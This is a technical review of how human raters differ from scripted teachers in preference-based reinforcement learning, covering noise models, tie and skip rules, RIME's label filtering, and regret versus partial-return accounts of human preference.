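Benchmarks exist to compare learning methods, but Metcalf and colleagues tested only one. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested three, with labels from both people and an oracle. The agents learned from fixed sets of recordings, and the raters were the researchers themselves, who watched pairs of three-second clips. Most datasets needed 100 to 500 answers and at most ten minutes of a rater's time.

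The three methods use different reward models. The simple one scores each step on its own and adds up the scores, as in the standard Bradley–Terry setup. The second, a recurrent network, accounts for what happened earlier in the clip. Preference Transformer, the new method, does that too and also learns which moments to weight more heavily.

The averages below come from eight runs per dataset, with four datasets in each row. In the first two rows, 0 is the score of a random agent and 100 that of an expert. The robot-arm row gives success rates in percent. Each cell has the score with the oracle's labels first and with human labels second:

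| Tasks | Simple model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 26 / 20 | 39 / 24 | 50 / 49 | 59 |
| Hopper and Walker | 80 / 62 | 86 / 71 | 80 / 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 / 73 | 73 / 69 | 78 / 75 | 79 |

On the Hopper and Walker tasks, the recurrent model does best with the oracle's labels, and Preference Transformer does no better than the simple model. With human labels, Preference Transformer does best, finishing 21 points ahead of the simple model. A reversal like this would make a scripted benchmark misleading about which model learns best from people.

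The change in the models' ranking between teachers depends on one set of Hopper recordings, on which Preference Transformer averaged 39 with the oracle's labels, with a standard deviation of 29. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer beats the recurrent model with both teachers, by 94 to 85 with the oracle and 89 to 82 with people. The simple model's drop with human labels also occurs only on Hopper. On Walker, it did about as well with people as with the oracle, or better.

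The maze results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Preference Transformer's averages with the two teachers are nearly equal, at 50 and 49, because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. In the two large mazes, switching from the oracle to people raised its score from 23 to 42 on one dataset and lowered it from 45 to 20 on the other.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also reports a bug in the standard version of this maze. In the recordings, the ant's goal changes from episode to episode, but in the test it is always the same. Fixing the bug lowered one algorithm's scores on the four datasets from between 55 and 66 to between 2 and 15. Kim and colleagues used this algorithm to train their agents, so their maze scores are weak evidence about either kind of teacher.

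### Gaps that change with the method

An and colleagues also compared human and oracle labels. Their method skips the reward model and trains the agent directly to act more like the preferred clips. They tested it against Preference Transformer combined with either IQL or CQL, two algorithms for learning from recordings. Their method and the IQL version did about equally well with either kind of label, but the CQL version did much worse with the oracle's.

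They take this as confirmation that human and scripted labels are not interchangeable, which seems fair. But the ranking didn't change. Their method led with both kinds of labels, and the CQL version already had the lowest average with people. The difference is also in the opposite direction from the one Kim and colleagues found for the simpler reward models, which did better with the oracle. So scripts don't always make a method look better than it is.

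A more recent example is *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets. Most of the difference comes from one set of Walker recordings, on which the score fell from 108 to 91. Kim and colleagues' three methods all scored between 108 and 111 on a dataset of the same name with human labels, so people's answers don't make that task hard for every learner. On the four robot-arm tasks, where people with no robotics background gave the answers, no score moved by more than two points. (Two of those tasks have identical scripted scores, down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.)

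Scores can differ this much even when the teacher stays the same. An and colleagues reran Preference Transformer on one Hopper dataset with the original code and human labels, and got an average of 60, where Kim and colleagues had reported 85. That 25-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between people and scripts in this literature.

### Why people and scripts give different labels

The lowest agreement on record between a single rater and a scripted reward function comes from the person who wrote the function, who should have agreed with it more than anyone. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The rater answered 1,000 queries about this manoeuvre, and the whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the rater and the reward function picked the same clip 60.7% of the time, while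 chance agreement would be about 50%.

The agent trained on those answers still learned to fly the loop, both in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. Merk and colleagues conclude that the answers were good and the reward function was limited, because people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to express as a formula. They may be right, but they didn't show the rater the same queries twice, so some of the disagreement could be the rater's inconsistency. Some could also arise because the reward function penalizes jerky control commands, which a rater can't see directly in a clip.

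The way software chooses queries also lowers agreement. Merk and colleagues drew many of their queries from pairs on which their reward models' predictions differed, and Metcalf and colleagues used the same principle. These pairs are probably hard for people too, so agreement could be 60% on them and much higher on pairs chosen at random.

Kim and colleagues chose pairs at random and still describe the disagreement between people and the oracle as quite high on all their tasks. In one example, the oracle picks the clip in which the ant gets closer to the goal, although the ant has flipped onto its back, and the rater picks the other clip. However, raters had written instructions to mark down a fallen ant even if it was closer to the goal. The oracle had no such rule, so the two teachers were using different criteria. A script with a penalty for flipping over would have picked the same clip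 as the rater.

There may be a more mundane cause as well. By Kim and colleagues' description, the maze's reward is zero unless the ant is near the goal. Many pairs of short clips would then have equal totals, and their formula for the oracle makes no provision for ties. If it picked a winner anyway, the choice would be arbitrary, and people would disagree with it about half the time. (Their example suggests that the oracle did respond to distance, so the description may be incomplete.)

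People's accuracy can also depend on the learning method, because the method determines which clips they see. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), raters who knew the field trained agents with PEBBLE and with a new method that starts from experience on related tasks. Their answers matched the ground-truth reward fairly well overall, but on the harder tasks they were more accurate with the new method. A better learner may therefore get more accurate answers from people, which help it improve further. The Mistake teacher can't reproduce this effect because its error rate is fixed.

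### Where the two main studies conflict

Metcalf and colleagues write that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate PbRL methods", where ablating a method means removing its parts one at a time to see which matter. Kim and colleagues warn that scripted evaluation "can generate misleading information" and call for a new benchmark. These positions are closer than they sound, because both groups found that people and the oracle often give different labels, and Metcalf and colleagues also caution that conclusions about an agent's final performance may not carry over to people.

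Kim and colleagues treat low agreement between human and scripted labels as a sign that scripted evaluation misleads. Metcalf and colleagues answer that agents can perform alike without high agreement. In their example, the run task, only 58% of labels matched, yet the two agents' returns were 1.01 and 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those agents had hardly begun to learn. The general point still holds, because a disagreement about two nearly identical clips does little harm. Agreement rates alone therefore can't show whether a benchmark misleads.

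The studies also disagree about whether a comparison between methods will come out the same with people as with scripts. This disagreement matters more because developers use scripted teachers to compare methods. Metcalf and colleagues claim more than they tested. They show that one method gives similar results with both teachers for the first 190,000 steps, but not that method A will still beat method B. Kim and colleagues and An and colleagues did compare several methods, and both found that the gaps between methods changed with the teacher. Their evidence is noisy, and neither found a reversal that holds up well, but it addresses the right question and favours caution. A large gap between two methods on scripted labels is probably safe to act on, and a small one isn't.

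The scores are also hard to interpret because Metcalf and colleagues grade both agents with the ground-truth reward, which determined the oracle's answers but not the crowd's. On the standing task, the agent trained on the crowd's answers scored 0.61 and the one trained on the oracle's scored 0.96. The crowd may have failed to teach standing, or it may have taught a way of standing that people like but that earns less ground-truth reward. Showing raters clips of the two finished agents and asking which one stands better would help settle the question, but the study didn't include such a test.

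### People against the faulty teachers

Christiano, Metcalf, Kim, An, Merk and their colleagues compared human raters with the oracle or with a script that follows the reward just as strictly. None ran B-Pref's Stoc, Mistake, Skip, Equal or Myopic teachers on the same queries as people. Their results can show that the oracle is an imperfect substitute for human raters, but not that adding those teachers' faults makes it a better one.

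Researchers nevertheless use the faults as if this were established. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adds B-Pref's noise so that its scripted labels "more closely resemble real humans". It uses two strengths of noise, which change 16% and 28% of the labels. The stronger setting is close to what Metcalf and colleagues measured, since their crowd's first-round labels differed from the oracle's on 25% of pairs for walking and 29% for standing. Lee and colleagues' own rate of 10% is well below those measurements.

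Even when people and scripts err at similar rates, their errors may affect the agent differently. When Cheng and colleagues reversed 30% of the answers at random, PEBBLE scored 431 out of about 1,000 on the walking task with 1,000 queries. Metcalf and colleagues' agent, trained on the crowd's answers for the same task with as many queries, averaged 80% of the reference return late in training. The two experiments used different versions of the learner, and some of the crowd's disagreements were ties, which do less damage than reversals. Even so, the difference suggests that human disagreement with the reward function is less harmful than random reversals at a similar rate.

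Metcalf and colleagues' data, which include 50 votes on each pair, could support a proper test. An experimenter could draw one vote at random for each query to imitate a single noisy rater, then train separate agents on those labels, on the majority labels, and on labels from each of B-Pref's six teachers. Comparing the agents would show which script, if any, comes closest to people.

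## Are human mistakes, ties and skips distributed as scripts assume?

B-Pref's Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten on average and is as likely to get an obvious query wrong as a close one. Its Equal and Skip teachers follow fixed rules based on reward. Human raters probably make more mistakes on close queries, and the best data on their ties and skips fit B-Pref's rules poorly.

### How often raters make mistakes

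Ibarz and colleagues report mistake rates of 5% to 10% among the contractors who compared their Atari clips. The Mistake teacher's 10% is at the top of that range. The researchers do not explain how they identified mistakes, and raters can disagree with the game score on purpose. In Pong and Breakout, for example, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. If the researchers counted every departure from the score as a mistake, the true rate of accidental mistakes is lower.

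When agents were trained on scripted answers, error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Most pairs of clips from this game contain no points, so few answers carry any information, and each wrong one probably does more harm. Mistakes only partly explain why the agent trained by people did badly there. The rater also penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

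Cheng and colleagues found a much higher rate. They asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong when judged against a reward function written by experts. In scripted tests with random errors, their method, RIME, failed on a running task when 40% of answers were wrong and on a walking task at 45%, even with ten times as many queries. Yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of a student's answers. The tasks differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that many of the students' errors did little harm. Some may not have been errors, if the students had a different idea of a good backflip.

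The two studies also chose their queries differently. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random, while Cheng and colleagues picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, as B-Pref does. That method tends to select close calls.

### Do mistakes cluster on close queries?

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing queries by how much reward models disagree favours close queries, assuming that the models' estimates are all equally noisy. Suppose three models estimate the gap between two segments' returns as −1, 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these into preference probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73%, which is a large disagreement. If the models instead estimate the gap as 4, 5 and 6, the estimates are just as far apart, but the probabilities are 98%, 99% and nearly 100%, so the models barely disagree.

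A rater who errs mostly on close queries will therefore err more often on queries chosen this way, while the Mistake teacher's error rate stays the same.

Results from the game Q\*bert give some evidence that raters miss small differences. The agent scores by covering tiles, and Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on scripted answers captured whether it had covered one tile or two in a short clip, while a model trained on human answers did not. Both models matched the score well over longer stretches of play, so missing the small differences did little harm. The game Hero showed a similar pattern. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the reward model, not the raters' answers. The raters may also have called those clips equal rather than picked the wrong one. A direct test would group queries by the size of the reward gap and count the wrong answers in each group.

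Reliability also seems to change during training. When Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people answer each query about a two-legged walker, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. People disagreed most while the agent was still flailing. Disagreement isn't necessarily error, but these results also cast doubt on a fixed error rate.

### Scripted teachers that err on particular pairs

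B-Pref has one teacher, Stoc, that errs mainly when two segments have similar rewards. Mu and colleagues built a cruder version that answers at random when two returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the agent's recent average, and correctly otherwise. ε is a threshold, although they call it the error rate. At ε = 0.3, the teacher could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs that the disagreement method selected. About half of its random answers on the rest would have been wrong, or roughly 32% to 38% of all its answers.

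This rule uses the returns of the whole episodes from which the segments came. Mu and colleagues argue that people judge an agent by its overall effectiveness. But a rater sees only the clips, and Ibarz and colleagues told their raters to judge only what was visible in them. If two episodes earn the same total, but one clip shows a fall and the other shows a steady stride, the script picks at random, even though a rater would know which clip is better.

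Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of errors. They use the term feature-dependent noise for labelling errors whose probability depends on what the two segments look like. Their main types are:

- Similarity noise makes errors more likely when two segments are alike. One version sets the probability of a reversed answer at 1/d², up to a maximum of 1, where d is the distance between the two recordings. At d = 2 the probability is 25%, and at d = 5 it is 4%. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed each recording into a shorter list of numbers.
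- Magnitude noise depends on how much the segments differ in the average size of some feature, such as the torques at the robot's joints. The idea is that large torques make a robot look unstable and so confuse the rater.
- Margin noise ranks the queries by the gap between the learner's own estimates of the two returns, then reverses the answers to those with the smallest gaps. At a noise rate of 20%, it reverses the closest fifth.
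- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others. Each query gets a weighted average of two scores, one for how uncertain the learner is and one for similarity or magnitude, and the highest-scoring queries get reversed answers.

Li and colleagues justify these rules by intuition. They did not fit any of the rules to raters' answers, and they leave the question of how often people make such errors for future work.

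Some of the rules are implausible descriptions of human raters. Margin noise depends on the learner's current predictions, which a rater cannot know. Early in training, the learner may score a walking robot and a fallen one about the same, so the script gets an easy question wrong. The script also reverses every answer in the selected group, whereas a confused rater would guess and be right about half the time. A rater would have to guess on 40% of the queries to get 20% wrong through guessing alone.

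The printed formula for magnitude noise depends on which segment comes first, although Li and colleagues assume that order makes no difference. If it gives a 75% chance of reversing the answer when segment A comes first, it gives a 25% chance when segment B comes first. The chance averages 50% over the two orders, so they must have adjusted the formula somehow to get the 10% to 40% noise rates in their experiments.

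### How RIME filters out suspect answers

RIME relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. If most answers are right, a reward model's predictions should soon disagree with the wrong ones. When the teacher picks a winner, RIME measures this disagreement by the cross-entropy loss on that answer.

Each time the reward model trains, RIME sorts the answers using two thresholds:

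1. It keeps answers whose surprise is below the lower threshold.
2. It reverses answers whose surprise is above 6.9, which means that the model gave them less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.
3. It leaves out everything in between.

RIME recalculates the lower threshold during training from the largest surprise among the answers it treated as correct in the previous update, plus an allowance for how much the surprise varies. The allowance starts large, because new behaviour can make correct answers look surprising, and shrinks as training goes on. RIME also pretrains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring new states before any answers arrive.

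RIME's filter works well when errors fall on easy queries. If the model gives the correct answer a 99% chance, a right answer has a surprise of 0.01 and a wrong one 4.6. On a close query, where the model gives the correct answer a 55% chance, a right answer has a surprise of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80. In Cheng and colleagues' test on Walker with 30% of answers reversed, the lower threshold settled at 0.97, so RIME would have kept both the right and the wrong answer to the close query.

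Errors that follow a pattern are a further problem because the reward model can learn them. If a teacher consistently gets a certain kind of pair wrong, the model may learn to predict the wrong answer for such pairs. RIME would then keep the mistakes and flag correct answers as suspect.

### What structured errors did to learning

Li and colleagues trained agents with RIME on three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. They compared each kind of noise with uniform noise, which reverses answers at random like the Mistake teacher. The table gives the average final return over five runs, first with 10% of answers reversed and then with 30%. The similarity columns use the plain distance between recordings, and returns on the arm tasks are on a larger scale:

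| Task | Uniform | Similarity | Magnitude | Margin | Similarity–margin hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 363 | 777 / 517 | 905 / 625 | 918 / 498 | 762 / 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 473 | 585 / 381 | 642 / 440 | 550 / 182 | 562 / 295 |
| Quadruped | 575 / 313 | 443 / 214 | 568 / 216 | 460 / 195 | 326 / 156 |
| Sweep Into | 3,467 / 1,718 | 1,587 / 197 | 2,388 / 3,897 | 2,399 / 1,618 | 2,430 / 385 |
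| Hammer | 4,058 / 2,391 | 1,378 / 851 | 3,369 / 1,477 | 2,568 / 860 | 1,748 / 821 |
| Button Press | 3,806 / 2,782 | 3,257 / 1,306 | 3,599 / 3,477 | 3,215 / 865 | 3,232 / 1,124 |

At a 10% noise rate, similarity noise and the hybrid did more damage than uniform noise on all six tasks. Margin noise did more damage than uniform noise on every task except Walker, at both noise rates. Magnitude noise was comparatively mild, and at 30% agents did better with it than with uniform noise on three tasks. Agents did worst on HalfCheetah at 40%, where they averaged 309 with uniform noise, 2 with margin noise and almost 0 with the hybrid.

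Individual results are unreliable. With 30% uniform noise on Sweep Into, for example, the standard deviation was 2,078, larger than the average. Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid of magnitude and margin noise. They tried several weightings and chose the "optimum" for each task and noise rate. That was probably the most damaging weighting, in which case the results exaggerate how harmful the hybrid typically is.

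Structured errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, which has no filter. On Hammer and Button Press at a 30% error rate, it did worse with uniform noise than with any of the seven structured kinds they tried. On Hammer, it scored 437 with uniform noise and between 592 and 1,584 with the others. RIME probably does comparatively well with uniform noise because its filter can find those errors, and it loses much of that advantage when the errors are structured.

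Li and colleagues write that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But they compared four methods, and if all were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. Comparing RIME with PEBBLE alone is fairer. In their tables, RIME beat PEBBLE in 20 of 28 cases on Walker, 24 of 28 on Quadruped and 10 of 28 on HalfCheetah, where the 28 cases are seven structured kinds of noise at four rates each. That makes 54 of 84 overall, so the filter helped more often than not.

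They also found a remedy that works if the experimenter knows what kind of errors to expect. With similarity noise on Walker, leaving out the most similar pairs improved on RIME when the researchers knew how many answers were wrong. When they didn't know, training on only the least similar half still helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%. Knowing the kind of errors in advance is a strong assumption to make about a real rater, but if people mostly confuse similar clips, it makes sense not to rely heavily on their answers about those clips.

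Clustered errors can be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues had an AI model that interprets images act as the teacher for a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version of the model got 46% of its answers wrong, mostly on pairs of nearly identical images, but the agent still learned the task. When errors were equally frequent but spread uniformly across pairs, the agent failed completely. On a harder task with a robot arm and a football, neither kind of teacher produced a successful agent. Li and colleagues see the model's errors as a simulation of realistic humans, but they measured no human errors, so the experiment can't show that people err in the same way.

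### Ties over the course of training

Li and colleagues trained their agents without ties. Their scripted teachers always choose a winner, and they left the AI model's "no difference" answers out of training. Human raters can often report that two clips are too similar to choose between. Li and colleagues argue that non-experts may not reliably notice the similarity, which is plausible, but the crowd raters in Metcalf and colleagues' study did use the tie option. In the first round, "equal" was the most common answer for some pairs on each task, while the oracle's labels for the same pairs included no ties.

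Most of the other first-round pairs got what Metcalf and colleagues call a weak preference. The term can be misleading because it describes how evenly the votes were divided, and raters had no way to say how strongly they preferred a clip. If half the raters are certain that the first clip is better and half are certain that the second is, the preference looks just as weak as if everyone had guessed.

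The Equal teacher declares a tie when two segments' returns differ by less than a tenth of the agent's current average segment return. This threshold rises as the agent improves, but ties don't necessarily become more common, because the gaps between segments may grow too. The share of ties depends on how much returns vary relative to their average. If returns follow a bell curve and the software picks pairs at random, about 11% of pairs are ties when the standard deviation is half the average return, and about 52% are when it is a tenth. Ties should therefore become more common under this rule once an agent performs consistently well, which should happen soonest on an easy task.

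On standing, the easiest task, the crowd's ties became steadily less common, roughly the opposite of B-Pref's rule. On walking and running, ties first declined and then increased around the middle of training. Metcalf and colleagues report in one passage that ties then fell again until the last round, but in another that they kept rising after step 110,000. Only the second account would fit B-Pref's rule.

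Two factors confound this test of the rule. The crowd's standing agent reached only about 60% of the reference return, so its behaviour may have stayed varied enough to keep ties rare. The software also favoured pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Researchers could settle the matter by running the Equal teacher on the same pairs and comparing its ties with the crowd's, round by round.

### "Equal", "cannot tell" and "both bad"

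A rater may decline to pick a winner because the clips are equally good, because it is hard to tell which is better, or because both are terrible. These reasons call for different treatment. If a rater who can't tell answers "equal" instead of skipping the query, the model is trained to treat the clips as equally good when one may be much better.

Metcalf and colleagues let raters answer "equal" or "cannot tell", and Ibarz and colleagues let them call two clips equally good or say they could not compare them. Neither group offered a separate option for two bad clips, so a rater who saw a robot lying on the ground in both clips could reasonably have called them equal or refused to compare them.

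Lee and colleagues assume that raters want to discard pairs in which neither clip earns much reward, so their Skip teacher discards them. Ibarz and colleagues' oracle instead called a tie when neither clip earned any points. Such ties made up a large share of its answers in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare. The two scripts therefore give the learner different information about the same situation, and a human rater might respond in either way.

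"Cannot tell" was the most common answer for 27 of the 200 pairs (13.5%) in Metcalf and colleagues' first round, and they removed those pairs from the data. They removed no more than that from any later round. The Skip teacher, by contrast, would probably skip few queries at first and more later, because its threshold starts very low and rises with the agent's average return, while some later queries still show the agent's early failures.

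Metcalf and colleagues write that they removed the 27 pairs from the standing, walking and running data. If the crowd rejected the same pairs for every task, the problem was probably in the clips, which may have been too chaotic to follow. A rule based on reward cannot reproduce that, because the reward for the same clip changes with the task. A pair was removed only if "cannot tell" beat three other options among 50 voters, so many individual raters may have chosen it on pairs that stayed in the data. The 13.5% therefore doesn't measure how often one person skips queries.

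## Do people judge a clip by its total reward, weighted towards the end?

B-Pref's teachers all judge a segment by the rewards inside it. The oracle adds them up, and the Myopic teacher adds them up but gives earlier steps less weight. Neither rule fits people very well. In the most direct test so far, raters of a simple driving game also cared about where the agent ended up, which a segment's total reward doesn't reflect. Psychologists have found that when people look back on an experience, they give extra weight to both its ending and its most intense moments. Nobody seems to have tested the Myopic teacher's formula on raters.

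### Totals or decisions?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proposed that raters judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. Write V(s) for the most reward the agent could still earn from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

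The probability of each answer then comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with regret in place of partial return and the sign reversed:

P(first segment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

The main example is a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one two-step segment the agent moves towards the goal, and in another it moves away, so both have a partial return of −2. If both start five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. The first agent ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that a rater will prefer the first segment 98% of the time, while the partial-return model predicts 50%. The Myopic teacher also scores the segments equally, because it applies the same weights to identical rewards.

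The two rules can also contradict each other. For example, one car might be speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, while another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the first car has the higher partial return. The second has the lower regret because it did as well as it could from a bad position, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer it.

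When outcomes depend partly on luck, regret depends on the decision, not its outcome. It is the sum, over all steps, of the best expected return from each state minus the expected return from taking the chosen action and then acting optimally. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues think people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

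### What 50 raters preferred

To see which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and each move subtracts 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Raters learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long. The researchers recruited 143 people and removed those who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

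The table shows the average cross-entropy loss of each model on answers held out from fitting, so lower is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 |

The last model gives a separate weight to each part of the regret formula, so it can reproduce either rule or something in between. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the end state's value was 0.94 and the weight on the start state's value was −0.53. Under pure regret these would be 1 and −1, and under pure partial return both would be zero. Raters therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it earned on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

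None of these models predicts individual answers especially well. The best gave the rater's actual answer an average probability of about 58%, partly because "same" answers can't score better than a coin flip on this loss. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models. This is some evidence against the Mistake teacher, but the data excluded everyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep, which probably removed many of the careless raters that teacher is meant to imitate.

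The researchers also chose many pairs on which the two rules disagree, which makes the difference easier to detect. And raters can think ahead much more easily from a position on a small map than from a clip of a walking robot, where they may have little idea what the best next movement would be. Still, something similar may happen with video. The raters who taught Christiano and colleagues' agent to play Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking before the score changed, much as the regret model predicts. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that raters may judge what they expect to happen next, or what nearly happened, instead of what is in the clip.

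### When the learner assumes the wrong rule

Most learning methods assume that raters judge clips by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a method learns if raters judge by regret instead. The reward model then estimates how much each action falls short of the best one, and the agent trains on that estimate as if it were the reward.

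If the estimate is perfect, this does no harm. The best action in every state scores 0 and worse actions score less, so an agent that maximises its total still acts optimally. It may also learn more easily, because each score shows whether the action was right before the agent reaches a distant goal.

Errors in the estimate can cause serious problems, though. If the best actions in a few states score slightly above 0, and the agent can go round a loop with a positive total, it can collect more by driving in circles than by finishing the task.

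The partial-return assumption has another weakness in tasks that end at a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no preference between segments of equal length, but in the grid example it changes the reward for each step from −1 to +1, so the best plan is to never reach the goal. This probably explains why the partial-return learner always did worse than random driving in the delivery game when Knox and colleagues trained it on their first batch of human answers. They had to collect more answers, including some on routes that ended after different numbers of moves. With all the data, both learners performed near-optimally, but the regret learner did so more often when trained on small sets of answers.

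Scripted benchmarks mostly hide these problems. The scripted teacher compares clips by partial return, as the learner assumes. The usual walking tasks also run for a fixed number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best.

### Changing the question changes the rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried to make raters follow one rule or the other in the same delivery game. They did this in three ways:

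- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling raters to use the numbers. Each group had about 40 people.
- They taught raters to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with 10 people per group. In a follow-up, raters learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged a space game with different rewards.
- They changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

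The table shows the percentage of answers that matched a strict version of the target rule, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Question wording | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without any intervention, raters' choices matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments. The training and wording experiments used mostly random routes, so the earlier result doesn't depend entirely on hand-picked pairs. Raters also found regret more natural. After training in the delivery game, those taught the partial-return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, while those taught the regret rule rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3.

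The changes towards partial return were large, and even the new wording produced a gain of about 10 percentage points. The gains for regret were smaller outside the first experiment, perhaps because people's judgments were already close to it. But the groups in the later experiments were tiny, and the significance tests use the number of answers instead of the number of people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Exclusions were also uneven. In the main training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 recruits from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

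Training raters to follow the learner's assumption didn't always help the learner. A partial-return learner often failed with answers from raters trained to use partial return, yet it did well with answers from raters trained to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the missing comparisons between routes of different lengths, and adding 50 scripted answers to such comparisons improved the results.

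All this makes it hard to write one script for "the human rater". Christiano and colleagues told their raters to pick the clip in which better things happen, which is close to the "outcomes" wording and may have pushed them towards partial return. (With text, the two rules usually coincide, because most language-model training treats a whole reply as a single step.)

### What raters expect of the agent

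The regret model assumes that the agent will play perfectly after the segment ends. A rater who doubts this might prefer a slow, safe route to a fast one along a cliff. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each of the 15 pairs showed a fast drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Before rating, some people watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither.

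The analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the crash viewer is the more cautious of the two about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the researchers used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a script that uses only the rewards within the clips would have given the same answers for all three groups.

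### Does the end of a clip count for more?

The best-known research on how people weigh the parts of an experience concerns the peak–end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. In 1993, Fredrickson and Kahneman had people watch short, plotless film clips while moving a slider to show how they felt, and then rate each clip as a whole. *From Experience to Memory* recounts that the peak and the final moments predicted the overall rating best. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* adds that the ratings were much the same after a shorter or longer delay, and whether or not people had used the slider.

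People also tend to give little weight to how long an experience lasted, which is called duration neglect. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Later they did it again, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. People preferred to repeat the longer version, although it contained more pain in total.

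These results support Myopic's general idea that endings matter, but they don't transfer easily to robot clips. *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites evidence that peak and end effects grow with the length of a sequence, and robot clips often last only a second or two. The clips are also not very emotional, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that the evidence for these effects is weaker for everyday episodes. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the time-weighted average of their feelings predicted the rating best, and the day's ending hardly mattered. That is much closer to the oracle's rule, though judging a day is very different from judging a clip.

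There is little evidence from people watching robots. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched videos of robots and then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of them. The average was 512 yen after a version with a positive peak and ending, and 409 after a negative one (p = 0.039). But the study measured generosity towards a robot and didn't ask people which of two clips showed better behaviour. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* does concern such comparisons. It treats the peak–end rule as a risk and loops the videos with no time limit to reduce this risk, but doesn't measure whether raters showed the bias. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the peak–end rule to motivate a learning method for corrections, which assumes that a robot's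 behaviour seems to improve up to some peak and then worsens until a person steps in.

### Is there any support for γ = 0.9?

There seems to be no direct human evidence for exponential weights, with γ = 0.9 or any other value. Knox and colleagues point out that people don't typically discount exponentially, but the research they cite is about waiting for future rewards. The Myopic teacher discounts past rewards, so that research neither supports nor refutes its formula.

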